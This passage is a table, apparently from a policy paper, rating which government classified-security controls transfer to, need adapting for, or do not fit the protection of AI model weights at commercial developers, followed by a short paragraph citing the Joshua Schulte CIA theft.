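| Alarmed rooms, guards and entry records | Transfers unchanged | Nothing, as long as they also cover checkpoints and backups |
| Hardware login tokens, control of removable drives and monitoring of administrators | Transfers unchanged | Nothing |
| Background investigations | Needs adapting | Private vetting by level of access, with government help for the most sensitive jobs |
| Accreditation | Needs adapting | An independent auditor in place of a government official |
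| SCIF construction and shielding | Needs adapting | The strictest rules only around systems that hold valuable weights |
| One closed network | Needs adapting | A research network with separate enclaves for weights |
| Approval of outside software | Needs adapting | Checks at the boundary, then signing for code that enters an enclave |
| US citizenship for all administrators | Does not fit | Would exclude too many skilled staff |
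| Clearances for all research staff | Does not fit | Commercial research gives the government no basis for granting them |
| Access only for cleared users | Does not fit | Public models need a separate service or a narrow gateway |

A developer doesn't need a government contract, a new building or a new kind of chip to adopt the controls that transfer unchanged. These controls would also address some of the government's own most damaging failures, such as the weak control of administrators and removable drives that let Joshua Schulte steal the CIA's hacking tools.
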